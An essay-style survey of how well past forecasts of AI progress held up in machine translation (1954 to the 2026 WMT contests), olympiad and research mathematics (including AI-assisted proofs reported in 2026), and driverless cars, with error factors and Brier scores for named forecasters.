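Biologists wanted protein structures for their own sake, whereas people wanted computers to win at chess and Go only to show that they could. In July 2022 DeepMind released predictions for nearly all the proteins known to science, and in 2024 Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, May 2026) describes an even larger open collection, made with a program called ESMFold2. Insiders made no great claims that meeting this challenge would show anything about machine intelligence.

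After the 2020 announcement, some people said that AlphaFold 2 would revolutionise drug development, according to *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It*, a 2024 article in Quanta Magazine. Many drugs are small molecules that stick to a protein, so chemists want to know where a molecule will attach and how strongly. The 2024 contest tested predictions of both, using data from two drug companies. AlphaFold 3 placed roughly half the molecules accurately enough to help a chemist choose what to make next, far better than an older method. But the proteins were well studied, and other research has found that accuracy drops sharply on unfamiliar ones.

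Predictions of how strongly the molecules would stick were much worse. The best had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the measured strengths, meaning it put two molecules in the right order about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The competitors' predictions got no better when the organisers gave them the measured structures, which showed exactly where each molecule sat, and asked them to try again.

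## Machine translation since 1954

Machine translation has had dated forecasts since its first public demonstration in January 1954, whereas protein researchers seldom put dates on theirs. Insiders in 1954 expected useful results within five years, which proved far too optimistic. By 1962 one of the field's best-known researchers was predicting that machines would never come close to qualified translators, and that proved far too pessimistic.

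### Georgetown and IBM, 1954

On 7 January 1954, a computer at IBM's headquarters in New York translated Russian sentences into English. IBM and Georgetown University had built the system together. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reports that it had 250 words and six grammar rules. IBM (1954) called the result "an unqualified success" in its press release.

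Leon Dostert, the Georgetown language scholar behind the project, admitted that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic translation might well be a fact "in important functional areas of several languages". Hutchins (2004) reprints the whole sentence from the Christian Science Monitor, along with Dostert's estimate that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which meant the vocabulary would grow eighty-fold while the rules grew less than twenty-fold. Plumb (1954) reported in the New York Times that IBM's Cuthbert Hurd also expected it to take three to five years. Hurd said IBM would design a special translating machine, to be ready by the time the Georgetown scholars believed they could finish the language side.

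Dostert hedged his forecast ("may well be"), and its criterion is vague. "Important functional areas" could mean rough translations of chemistry abstracts, a much lower standard than professional translation.

### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician who had worked on machine translation at MIT, was more doubtful from the start. In *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954), he listed what translating a novel requires, including knowledge of the author's life and some creative ability. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that he had given up all hope of translating literature by machine and was aiming at technical prose. Six years later, he had also given up on fully automatic, high-quality translation of technical prose.

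His best-known argument, from Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, uses a very short children's story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." John is very happy. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages have separate words for the two. The argument runs roughly as follows:

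1. A good translation has to pick the right meaning of "pen".
2. Grammar and the rest of the story don't settle it. Readers get it right because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen.
3. A machine would therefore need the same knowledge, which means a dictionary plus a universal encyclopedia, and a way to draw conclusions from it.
4. Nobody can give a machine such an encyclopedia, because the facts people know are practically endless.

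He concluded that "no existing or imaginable program" could get the sentence right, and called the encyclopedia "utterly chimerical".

Bar-Hillel's example, like the one about the trophy that doesn't fit in the suitcase, depends on knowing what fits into what. Levesque's group proposed the trophy example as a test half a century later. Levesque thought a machine that passed would have common sense, while Bar-Hillel thought no machine could pass.

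Later systems disproved the fourth premise. Nobody wrote the encyclopedia, but language models learned much of its would-be content from ordinary text, including the usual sizes of boxes and pens. They now routinely handle sentences like the box-and-pen example, although that example has been in print since 1960 and their training data certainly includes discussions of it.

The third premise has held up better, with some qualifications. A program that only counts which words occur together can choose the right meaning for most ambiguous words, since "ink" near "pen" is a strong clue. World knowledge matters for the rest, and the systems that do best on whole documents are general language models that have absorbed a lot of it. Bar-Hillel also assumed that high quality means getting every such sentence right, which people don't manage either. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that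 expert raters in contests from 2022 to 2024 marked at least one error in between 19% and 87% of professionally translated passages, depending on the languages.

Bar-Hillel (1962) turned the argument into a forecast that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific and technical texts. He called those who agreed a small but growing minority. One of them was Anthony Oettinger, who had worked on machine translation at Harvard. Oettinger (1963) accepted the critique's main points and blamed the high hopes on propagandists and the wishful thinking of potential users.

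Bar-Hillel's advice has a more mixed record than his argument. His main report, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), said that high-quality, partly mechanised commercial translation was attainable "in the near future". Translators now commonly correct machine output, though this took far longer than that phrase suggests. The report also criticised the "overestimation of statistics", but later progress came from statistical methods. Karpathy made the same kind of mistake about photographs, and AlQuraishi about proteins.

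### ALPAC

By 1964 the US agencies funding the research were worried about the lack of progress, and they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Labs. The committee's report, Pierce (1965), defines machine translation as producing useful text "without recourse to human translation or editing". It says that nobody had translated general scientific text by machine under that definition, and that there was no immediate prospect of it. Its evidence was that the Georgetown project still needed people to edit its output after eight years of work.

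The report came out in November 1966. Nelson (1967), covering it for *Science*, wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says the report ended substantial US funding for some twenty years, and that for years afterwards an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful". In *Machine Translation over Fifty Years*, Hutchins puts the funding gap at more than a decade, which is probably the safer figure.

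ALPAC's finding was right about the next few years. It gave no date, so it has no error factor. But the committee's definition of success excluded the quick translations into poor English that already satisfied many scientists at the US Atomic Energy authority and at Euratom in Italy, where the Georgetown system was running.

The ALPAC report also makes Dostert's forecast harder to score, because his optimism contributed to the disappointment that led to funding cuts, and those cuts delayed progress further. They explain only part of the delay, since research continued outside the United States and the methods that eventually worked needed computers and collections of digital text that didn't exist in 1966.

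### What each method added

The early systems ran on dictionaries and grammar rules that people wrote by hand. Hutchins, in *Machine Translation*, describes how the approach revived in the 1980s, mostly in "transfer" systems, which analyse the structure of the source sentence, convert it into a structure for the other language, and build a sentence from that. This worked tolerably for narrow subjects. On broader ones, each ambiguous word needed more rules, and the rules conflicted with each other.

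Around 1990, researchers at IBM began to learn translation from examples instead, using records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor is the probability that someone would write e, so it favours fluent English. The second is the probability that e would be translated as f, so it favours the right meaning. The program estimated both by counting, so no linguist had to write rules. Its weakness was that it looked at only a few words at a time.

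Neural networks took over in the mid-2010s, using the two-network design that Google's captioning team borrowed. They processed the whole sentence and represented words as lists of numbers, so what they learned about one word carried over to similar ones. Their output was much more fluent, but most systems still translated each sentence without using the sentences around it.

Large language models learn from general text as well as from translations, and the better ones can translate a whole document at once while following instructions about tone or terminology. In the 2025 edition of the annual contest run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), all but one of the outside teams used a large language model. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the material as whole documents with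 the paragraphs intact. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did so for 27% and had to translate the rest paragraph by paragraph.

### Microsoft's claim of parity

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that a neural system had matched human translators on Chinese news. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. The study used about 2,000 sentences from WMT's 2017 test. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence at a time with one English version, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the English conveyed the meaning. The best system's scores did not differ significantly from those of professional translations that Microsoft had commissioned, and were higher than those of amateur translations.

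This definition is lenient because a small or noisy study can easily miss a real difference. Two groups of researchers also objected to the design.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's machine translations with human ones. When judging how well single sentences conveyed the meaning, the translators preferred the machine 50% of the time and the human 41%, which was not a significant difference. When they saw whole documents, they preferred the human 52% to 37%. A program that works sentence by sentence may translate the same name in two different ways, which readers can't notice from one sentence. On fluency, the translators preferred the human version even for single sentences.

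*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found that half of the "Chinese" test sentences had been translated from English articles. Translated text tends to be simpler and is easier to translate back. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation was significantly better than the machine translation. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the two than non-experts did.

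Microsoft's result was real, but it was about isolated sentences, many of them unusually easy, as judged by people who were not translators.

### People against machines in 2025

WMT has since corrected for all of these objections. In 2025 its source texts were all originals, its raters saw each passage in its document, and most of them were professionals. They marked errors and then gave a score from 0 to 100. Professional agencies supplied the human translations. These are the scores for 13 of the 15 language pairs that had one:

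| Languages | Human | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 |
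| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

The other two pairs were scored on a different scale. Human translators beat the machines from Japanese to Chinese and tied with two of them from English to Korean. Picking the best of many machines after seeing the results makes machines look better than they are, but a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, equalled or beat the human translation in 10 of the 15 pairs.

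The human scores depend heavily on which agency did the work. Kocmi and colleagues point out that these translations don't get the checking that sworn or published translations get, and that a Russian version scoring 70.5 is probably not the best a professional can do. The organisers also picked many of the texts because they expected them to be hard for machines to translate. The raters often disagreed, and for English to Chinese the correlation between their scores was only 0.23.

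By type of text, literary passages got the highest scores and speech the lowest, which looks like a spectacular refutation of Bar-Hillel's view of literature. It isn't quite that. The English literary text was a piece of amateur fan fiction, the organisers had not selected it for difficulty, and a method based on marking errors can miss a dull style. Comparing Gemini with the human translators in twelve of the pairs gives a different picture:

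| Type of text | Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the human |
|---|---|
| Literary | 3 of 10 pairs |
| News | 6 of 12 |
| Speech | 9 of 12 |
| Social media | 10 of 12 |

Some of these differences are tiny, but stories were clearly where people did best relative to the machine. The speech results may overstate how well the machine did against people, because the organisers mention correcting the automatic transcripts only for the translators who worked from Czech.

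### The 2026 results

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed that year's translation ratings and found that translations people had written from scratch ranked first overall. Machine output that people had corrected ranked eighth when every passage counted equally and second when every document did.

These results are weak evidence that human translators have regained ground. Only six of the 16 language pairs in the analysis had human versions, and they include Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese, where people had already won in 2025. Raters also scored different systems on different passages. The entry from Kanojia's group, a selection from several models' output, allows a fairer comparison. It scored 5.7 points below the from-scratch human translations on passages where raters had scored both, and 5.9 points below the average of six leading machine systems on a larger set,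 so people and the best machines were probably about level. Video and images remain a weak point for machines. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on plain text documents and 74.7 on those with a video or screenshots.

Automatic judging would have produced a different winner. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), Kim's group used a language model to rank the same contest's entries. The from-scratch human translations had an average rank of 13.3, in the middle of the table, while the corrected machine output averaged 1.3. This method may simply give better ranks to translations that stay close to the structure of the original.

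Outside the contest, professionals still improve on machine translations. In a sample of commercial work, raters preferred the final human-edited version 61% of the time and the raw machine translation 14% of the time (Haemmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker 2026, *LocQE*).

### Scoring seventy years of forecasts

For chess, the choice between two possible dates hardly changed the error factor. For translation it changes almost everything. Dostert's forecast gives these factors:

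| Criterion | Date met | If he meant five years | If he meant three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful rough draft, Russian only | about 1964 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Useful drafts in several languages | mid-1980s | about 6 | about 10 |
| Parity on single news sentences | March 2018 | 12.8 | 21.4 |
| Parity with professionals across languages and documents | not yet | at least 14.6 | at least 24.3 |

Only the first two rows test what Dostert said, since his forecast was limited to "important functional areas" and didn't mention matching human translators. The other two test what many people took him to mean. Anyone who rejects Microsoft's claim could use 2024 for the third row, when human translations ranked first in none of the three language pairs that Kim and colleagues examined, after five out of six in the two years before. That would raise 12.8 only to about 14. (A 2016 survey of AI researchers used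 yet another standard, translating as well as a fluent amateur.)

The last row stays open because people still won in five of the 15 language pairs in 2025 and machine translation into Maasai was useless. A less demanding scorer, considering only widely spoken languages and ordinary agency work, could reasonably say that machines met the challenge in 2025.

Bar-Hillel's "never" gets an error factor of zero, the lowest possible, because a finite wait divided by an infinite one is zero. Machines had certainly approached qualified translators by 2018, 56 years after he wrote. He understood the problem far better than Dostert did, and for the first few decades anyone who listened to him would have made better plans. But because nobody could see how to solve the problem, he wrongly concluded that it would never be solved.

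Dostert and his colleague Paul Garvin told reporters that they had chosen Russian because it was difficult, and that a system able to translate it could handle anything. Machines now translate into Russian better than the agency WMT hired, but the same models can barely write Maasai. For a system that learns from examples, the amount of available text matters much more than how hard the grammar is.

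## Mathematics: from the olympiad to open problems

Forecasts about mathematics are easier to score than most. A proof is either valid or not, and a computer can check it if someone writes it out in enough detail, whereas judges often disagree about a translation. Yet in the last ten years, forecasts about mathematics have been some of the least accurate, nearly always because forecasters expected progress to take far longer than it did.

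### The IMO Grand Challenge

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for the best young mathematicians who haven't started university. Contestants get six problems worth seven points each, three per day over two days, with four and a half hours each day. About 8% win gold. The problems can be solved without calculus, but they often require an idea beyond the standard methods.

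De Moura (2019), in *IMO Grand Challenge*, announced on 7 September of that year a challenge to build an AI that wins gold. Leonardo de Moura had created Lean, a computer language in which a program can check every step of a proof, and his Microsoft colleague Daniel Selsam was one of the challenge's founders. The IMO Grand Challenge page proposed these rules:

- The AI receives each problem in Lean and must answer with a proof in Lean.
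- Lean must be able to check each proof within ten minutes, and there is no partial credit.
- The AI has the same time as a human contestant but can use any amount of computing power.
- The AI must be open-source, easy to reproduce and public before the first day of the contest, and it can't use the internet.
- It must earn enough points for a gold medal.

The founders described the rules as preliminary and set no date, so the challenge itself has no error factor. They clearly thought it was hard. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who joined the committee, had "just laughed" when the idea came up at a conference that April. A year later de Moura told Quanta Magazine that Lean would "probably get a zero" (*At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold*, 2020).

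The rules didn't cover proofs in ordinary language. According to a reply in Lacker's forum thread *Current status?* (2020), this was because Selsam had thought such proofs so far out of reach for a machine that he promised to resign if one managed them. In January 2023 Selsam joined the thread to say that formal proof was "now the underdog" and that he had indeed resigned, having found a new job. He argued that language models got reliably better as they grew and that there was plenty of data and computing power left to use, whereas the formal approach needed a lot of tedious human work that nobody had much incentive to do. He turned out to be right, although six months later one of the olympiad's markers gave ChatGPT the first problem of that year's contest and got nonsense.

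### Gold in July 2025

In 2024 two DeepMind systems together scored 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. A year later, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Google language model had solved five of the six problems within the time limit, reading the problems and writing its proofs in ordinary language. The olympiad's markers gave it 35 points. OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the same five problems, and *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes the company calling the result a "longstanding grand challenge in AI".

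Neither model met the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, because neither used Lean or was open-source. Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*, made this point on the Lean forum and objected to dropping agreed criteria afterwards. Buzzard agreed that the challenge had "absolutely" been meant to require both. The founders had left out the approach that succeeded, working without Lean, because they thought it was harder.

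Programs that did use Lean were close behind. ByteDance (2025) reported that its program officially scored 30 points, a silver, after three days of attempts, and completed the first five problems after the contest. Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025), which combined Lean with reasoning in ordinary language, also reached the gold standard on that year's problems, so the choice of criterion changes who won but hardly changes the date.

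By July 2026 a gold medal for an AI was no longer remarkable. A model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to get a perfect score, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (InternetUA, 2026) adds that Huawei also reported a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved.

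### Four forecasts of the gold medal

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, subject experts gave this outcome a probability of 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave it 2.3%.

The best-known individual forecasts come from a November 2021 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. They forecast whether an AI built before one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win gold at it under the contest's time limits (Christiano 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). Christiano gave a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano had started at under 4% but raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs, as he explained in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a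 prediction market on the question. In 2025, he accepted that the answer was yes.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |

All four scored far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. But things with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve, so a single result can't show that 8% was a bad estimate. It can only be evidence for one forecaster over another. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit" of credit if it happened. Taken literally, this means that someone who had trusted them equally should then give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A commenter objected that this was far too much because neither man had spent much effort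 on the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

Christiano said he had never worked on theorem proving, so his forecast is weak evidence of what insiders expected. One commenter thought that most people in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. Another had just bet the prediction market down from 58% to 40%, calling it "a steal". Even at 40%, the market would have scored 0.36, much better than any of the named forecasters.

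Christiano also gave a probability of under 4% that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these olympiads, and that forecast held up. DeepMind's system solved the hardest problem of 2024 but took far longer than the contest allows, and in 2025 neither gold-winning model solved the sixth and hardest problem. But he was wrong to think that failing on the hardest problems would keep AI from winning gold.

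### Proofs of famous conjectures

There were good reasons to be cautious about the gold medals. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, rejected the idea that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon ("Obviously not"). Litt pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years.

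In May 2026, ten months after the gold medals, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician writes that if a person had submitted the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, the advice would have been to accept it "without any hesitation", a standard no earlier AI proof had come close to.

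The next results were on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down, on 8 September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same problem.

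Hardly anyone noticed, because that same day Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes both announcements. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from the estimate given by a known formula. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and independent checkers confirmed it the next day.

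### The forecasts that failed most

The median answers in a 2016 survey of AI researchers were 35 years until an AI could match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard contest for university students, and 50 years until one could prove theorems worthy of top journals (Levermore, 2023). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the full wording of the theorem question from a later survey, which required the machine to prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also to come up with them.

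The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the richest labs could do it within a year of choosing to. *Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025) found that the best models did very well on problems in the style of the Putnam but less well on those from the 2024 contest. By July 2026, AI systems were getting perfect olympiad scores and had solved an important research problem, so winning the Putnam must have been feasible by the survey's definition. That gives an error factor of at most 0.3.

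The researchers had given only a 10% chance that AI would match top Putnam entrants within 15 years, but it did so at least five years before even that optimistic date. They also gave a 10% chance that AI would prove journal-worthy theorems within ten years. A machine that routinely proves such theorems could presumably do well in a student contest, so the 10% date for the Putnam should have been the earlier of the two.

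Whether a machine has met the theorem milestone depends on how strictly one reads it. The unit distance result was good enough for a top journal, but it was only one result, and Erdős, not the machine, had posed the question. The case that machines do this routinely grew quickly. By August 2026, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) had found 717 named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, of which 103 were still open and 93 were partly solved. The solved problems included the Lindenstrauss retraction problem, open since 1964. The requirement that the machine choose its own theorems is harder to judge, and a strict scorer could still call the milestone unmet.

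The worst miss came from the December 2024 survey, in which the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI did so in less than two years. The error factor is 0.06 if measured to the Navier–Stokes solution and 0.07 if measured to the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

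These forecasts look very different beside two older ones for much the same achievement:

| Forecaster | Year made | Predicted | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, an important new theorem | 1957 | by 1967 | 3.9 (Robbins theorem) or 6.9 (unit distance) |
| Reddy, a mathematical discovery | 1988 | by 2018 | 1.3 |
| AI researchers, matching the best in the Putnam | 2016 | 2051 | at most 0.3 |
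| AI researchers, theorems for top journals | 2016 | 2066 | 0.2, if unit distance counts |
| AI researchers, a famous unsolved problem | 2024 | about 2054 | 0.06 |

Reddy's factor is based on the unit distance result, with the thirty-year horizon of his list taken as a forecast. Researchers at first expected AI to prove an important theorem within ten years, and later expected it to take fifty. The 1957 and 1988 forecasts underestimated the difficulty, but the three made since 2016 overestimated it, by much more than Reddy's 1988 forecast had underestimated it.

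People who followed AI closely did better, though still badly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The panel gave this only a 10% chance of happening by 2027, for a Brier score of 0.81. A quarter of the experts gave it at least a 50% chance by 2030. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel, gave a similar event a 7% chance by the end of 2027 and now calls that forecast "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who did predict it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

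Forecasts of test scores failed in the same way. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems with known answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experts who gave even odds that AI would reach 55% on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Todd was more optimistic than most and expected 32% at the end of 2026. By his account, models scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

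### Why the experts were so late

Many people, including Todd, expected a wide gap between solving contest problems and having new ideas. Litt's comparison of hours with months also suggests one. In 2020 Buzzard cited Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which starts from one clever idea, and said "You cannot get computers to get that idea". But in the same interview he suggested that a computer might find it by having thousands of ideas and rejecting them until one worked.

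The gap exists, but it was much narrower than people thought. Epoch AI also keeps a list of problems that nobody had solved. By autumn 2026, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), ten of the 49 had fallen, five to AI alone and five to people working with AI. That is 20%, compared with 94% on the problems with known answers. Some of the difference is unavoidable, since a problem only gets onto the list if people have failed to solve it. The solved ones weren't all easy, either:

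| Epoch AI's rating of the problem | Solved |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 6 of 22 |
| Solid result | 2 of 18 |
| Major advance | 1 of 6 |
| Breakthrough | 1 of 3 |

Forecasters also underestimated how well mathematics suits reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the reasoning behind the correct ones more likely. This works best where marking is easy and reliable. A program can compare a numerical answer with the right one, and Lean can check a whole proof. Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO* noted that this kind of reward is easy to scale up.

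DeepMind's AlphaProof, one of the two systems behind the silver medal, shows how much practice this allows. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* describes how the team used a language model to turn about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof then tried to prove. DeepMind had mastered Go in a similar way, but here a proof checker replaced the rules that decide who wins. Learned systems for RNA and rare languages are short of examples, whereas a system for mathematics can produce its own and check which ones are right.

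Proof checkers also let people accept proofs that are too long for anyone to read. Without Lean, a 17-million-line proof would be useless. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that Lean confirms that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results, a far stricter test than asking another AI whether the argument looks convincing. People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove, but that is much less work.

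Forecasters misread the trend as well. Todd says in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also treated test scores as rising in a straight line. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. A forecaster who counts only the two points gained will expect the next two to take just as long.

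A few people expected cost to be an obstacle. When Selsam made his case for language models in 2023, Mario Carneiro, another member of the Lean forum, replied that the models were becoming so expensive that their owners wouldn't bother running them on some researcher's mathematics problem. That was a reasonable worry about ordinary problems, but AI companies turned out to want famous ones solved for the publicity, much as IBM had wanted to beat Kasparov.

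### What solving a famous problem shows

The olympiad predicted later progress better than chess or the Winograd schemas did. In 2020 Quanta Magazine wrote that a machine that excelled at it would have matched "an important dimension of human cognition". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came sixteen months after the first gold medals, so the skill carried over from contests to research. It did not carry over to everything, since models that can do research mathematics still miscount objects in photographs.

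Progress within mathematics was uneven too. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt says that models were much better at optimisation than at algebraic geometry and number theory, where they were "just not that good". The Riemann hypothesis is a problem in number theory, so models may not stay weak in these areas for long.

On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, said that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. In their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

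The Riemann proof, published ten weeks later, is close to an ideal example of their point. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". When a person proved a theorem, at least one person usually understood why it was true. Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing why, much as biologists can predict a protein's shape without knowing how it folds.

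A fair reply is that mathematicians chose this proxy themselves. They drew up lists of famous problems, and the Clay prize is for a correct proof, whether or not anybody finds it illuminating. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), which appeared a month before the statement, concedes part of this. It warns that if AI is as capable as the boldest claims suggest, mathematicians will struggle to preserve their present culture if they keep prizing the number of problems solved. Even a proof that nobody understands is useful, because other mathematicians can build on the result. Some AI proofs are also readable, including the one that would have earned a recommendation to the *Annals*.

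The medallists' argument is about what mathematics is for, and it doesn't make the machines any less capable. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* shares their view that the creative core of mathematics is discovering and understanding concepts, but asks how anyone can rule out AI overtaking people at every kind of thinking once it has solved problems that generations of mathematicians could not. Christiano had already written in 2022 that an olympiad gold by 2025 would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

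## Driverless cars and household robots

AI researchers expected machines to take decades to solve a famous mathematical problem, but machines solved it in two years. By contrast, the people building machines for driving and housework have mostly promised results years too early.

### The DARPA contests

In 2000 the US Congress set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles be uncrewed by 2015. To get outsiders working on the problem, the military's research agency, DARPA, offered prizes for vehicles that could complete a course without a driver or remote control.

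| Contest | Course | Finalists | Finishers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 | about 7 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | just under 7 hours |
| November 2007 | about 60 miles of mock city streets | 11 | 6 | just over 4 hours |

Carnegie Mellon University's car went furthest in DARPA's 2004 race for driverless cars. In the next race, nineteen months later, all but one of the finalists beat that distance, and Stanford University's car won. Carnegie Mellon won the 2007 race, in which the cars also had to obey traffic rules, cross junctions, park, and share the road with other driverless cars and human drivers.

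After such fast progress, driverless taxis looked close. Google hired people from both winning teams and in 2009 started the project that became the company Waymo. But a contest of this kind provides very little evidence about reliability. If failures occur at random and a car has driven n miles without one, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n per mile (the usual 95% limit). A car that drives 60 miles without a failure could therefore still fail every 20 miles on average. To show that a car fails less than once in a million miles, its makers need to drive it about three million miles without a failure.

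### What the builders promised

These are some of the best-known forecasts of the next decade:

- **September 2012:** Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could use driverless cars.
- **March 2015:** Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his eldest son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that the team was committed to making sure he wouldn't need one.
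- **December 2015:** Elon Musk said Tesla was about two years from complete autonomy.
- **August 2016:** Ford promised large numbers of ride-hailing cars without steering wheels in 2021.
- **November 2017:** General Motors planned a large-scale service in dense cities in 2019.
- **March 2018:** Waymo announced up to 20,000 new cars, enough for about a million trips a day, by 2022.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has tracked a longer list of executives' forecasts, which he copied down in March 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) reported that 12 of the 21 had passed their dates without coming true. Five years later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counted 18 of 20 as past their dates and judged that none of the 18 had come true, even late.

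Urmson was clearly an insider, but his statement was more of a goal than an estimate. Some of the others were executives with shares to sell. Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. It had none, and Brooks said the forecast had certainly helped Tesla's share price.

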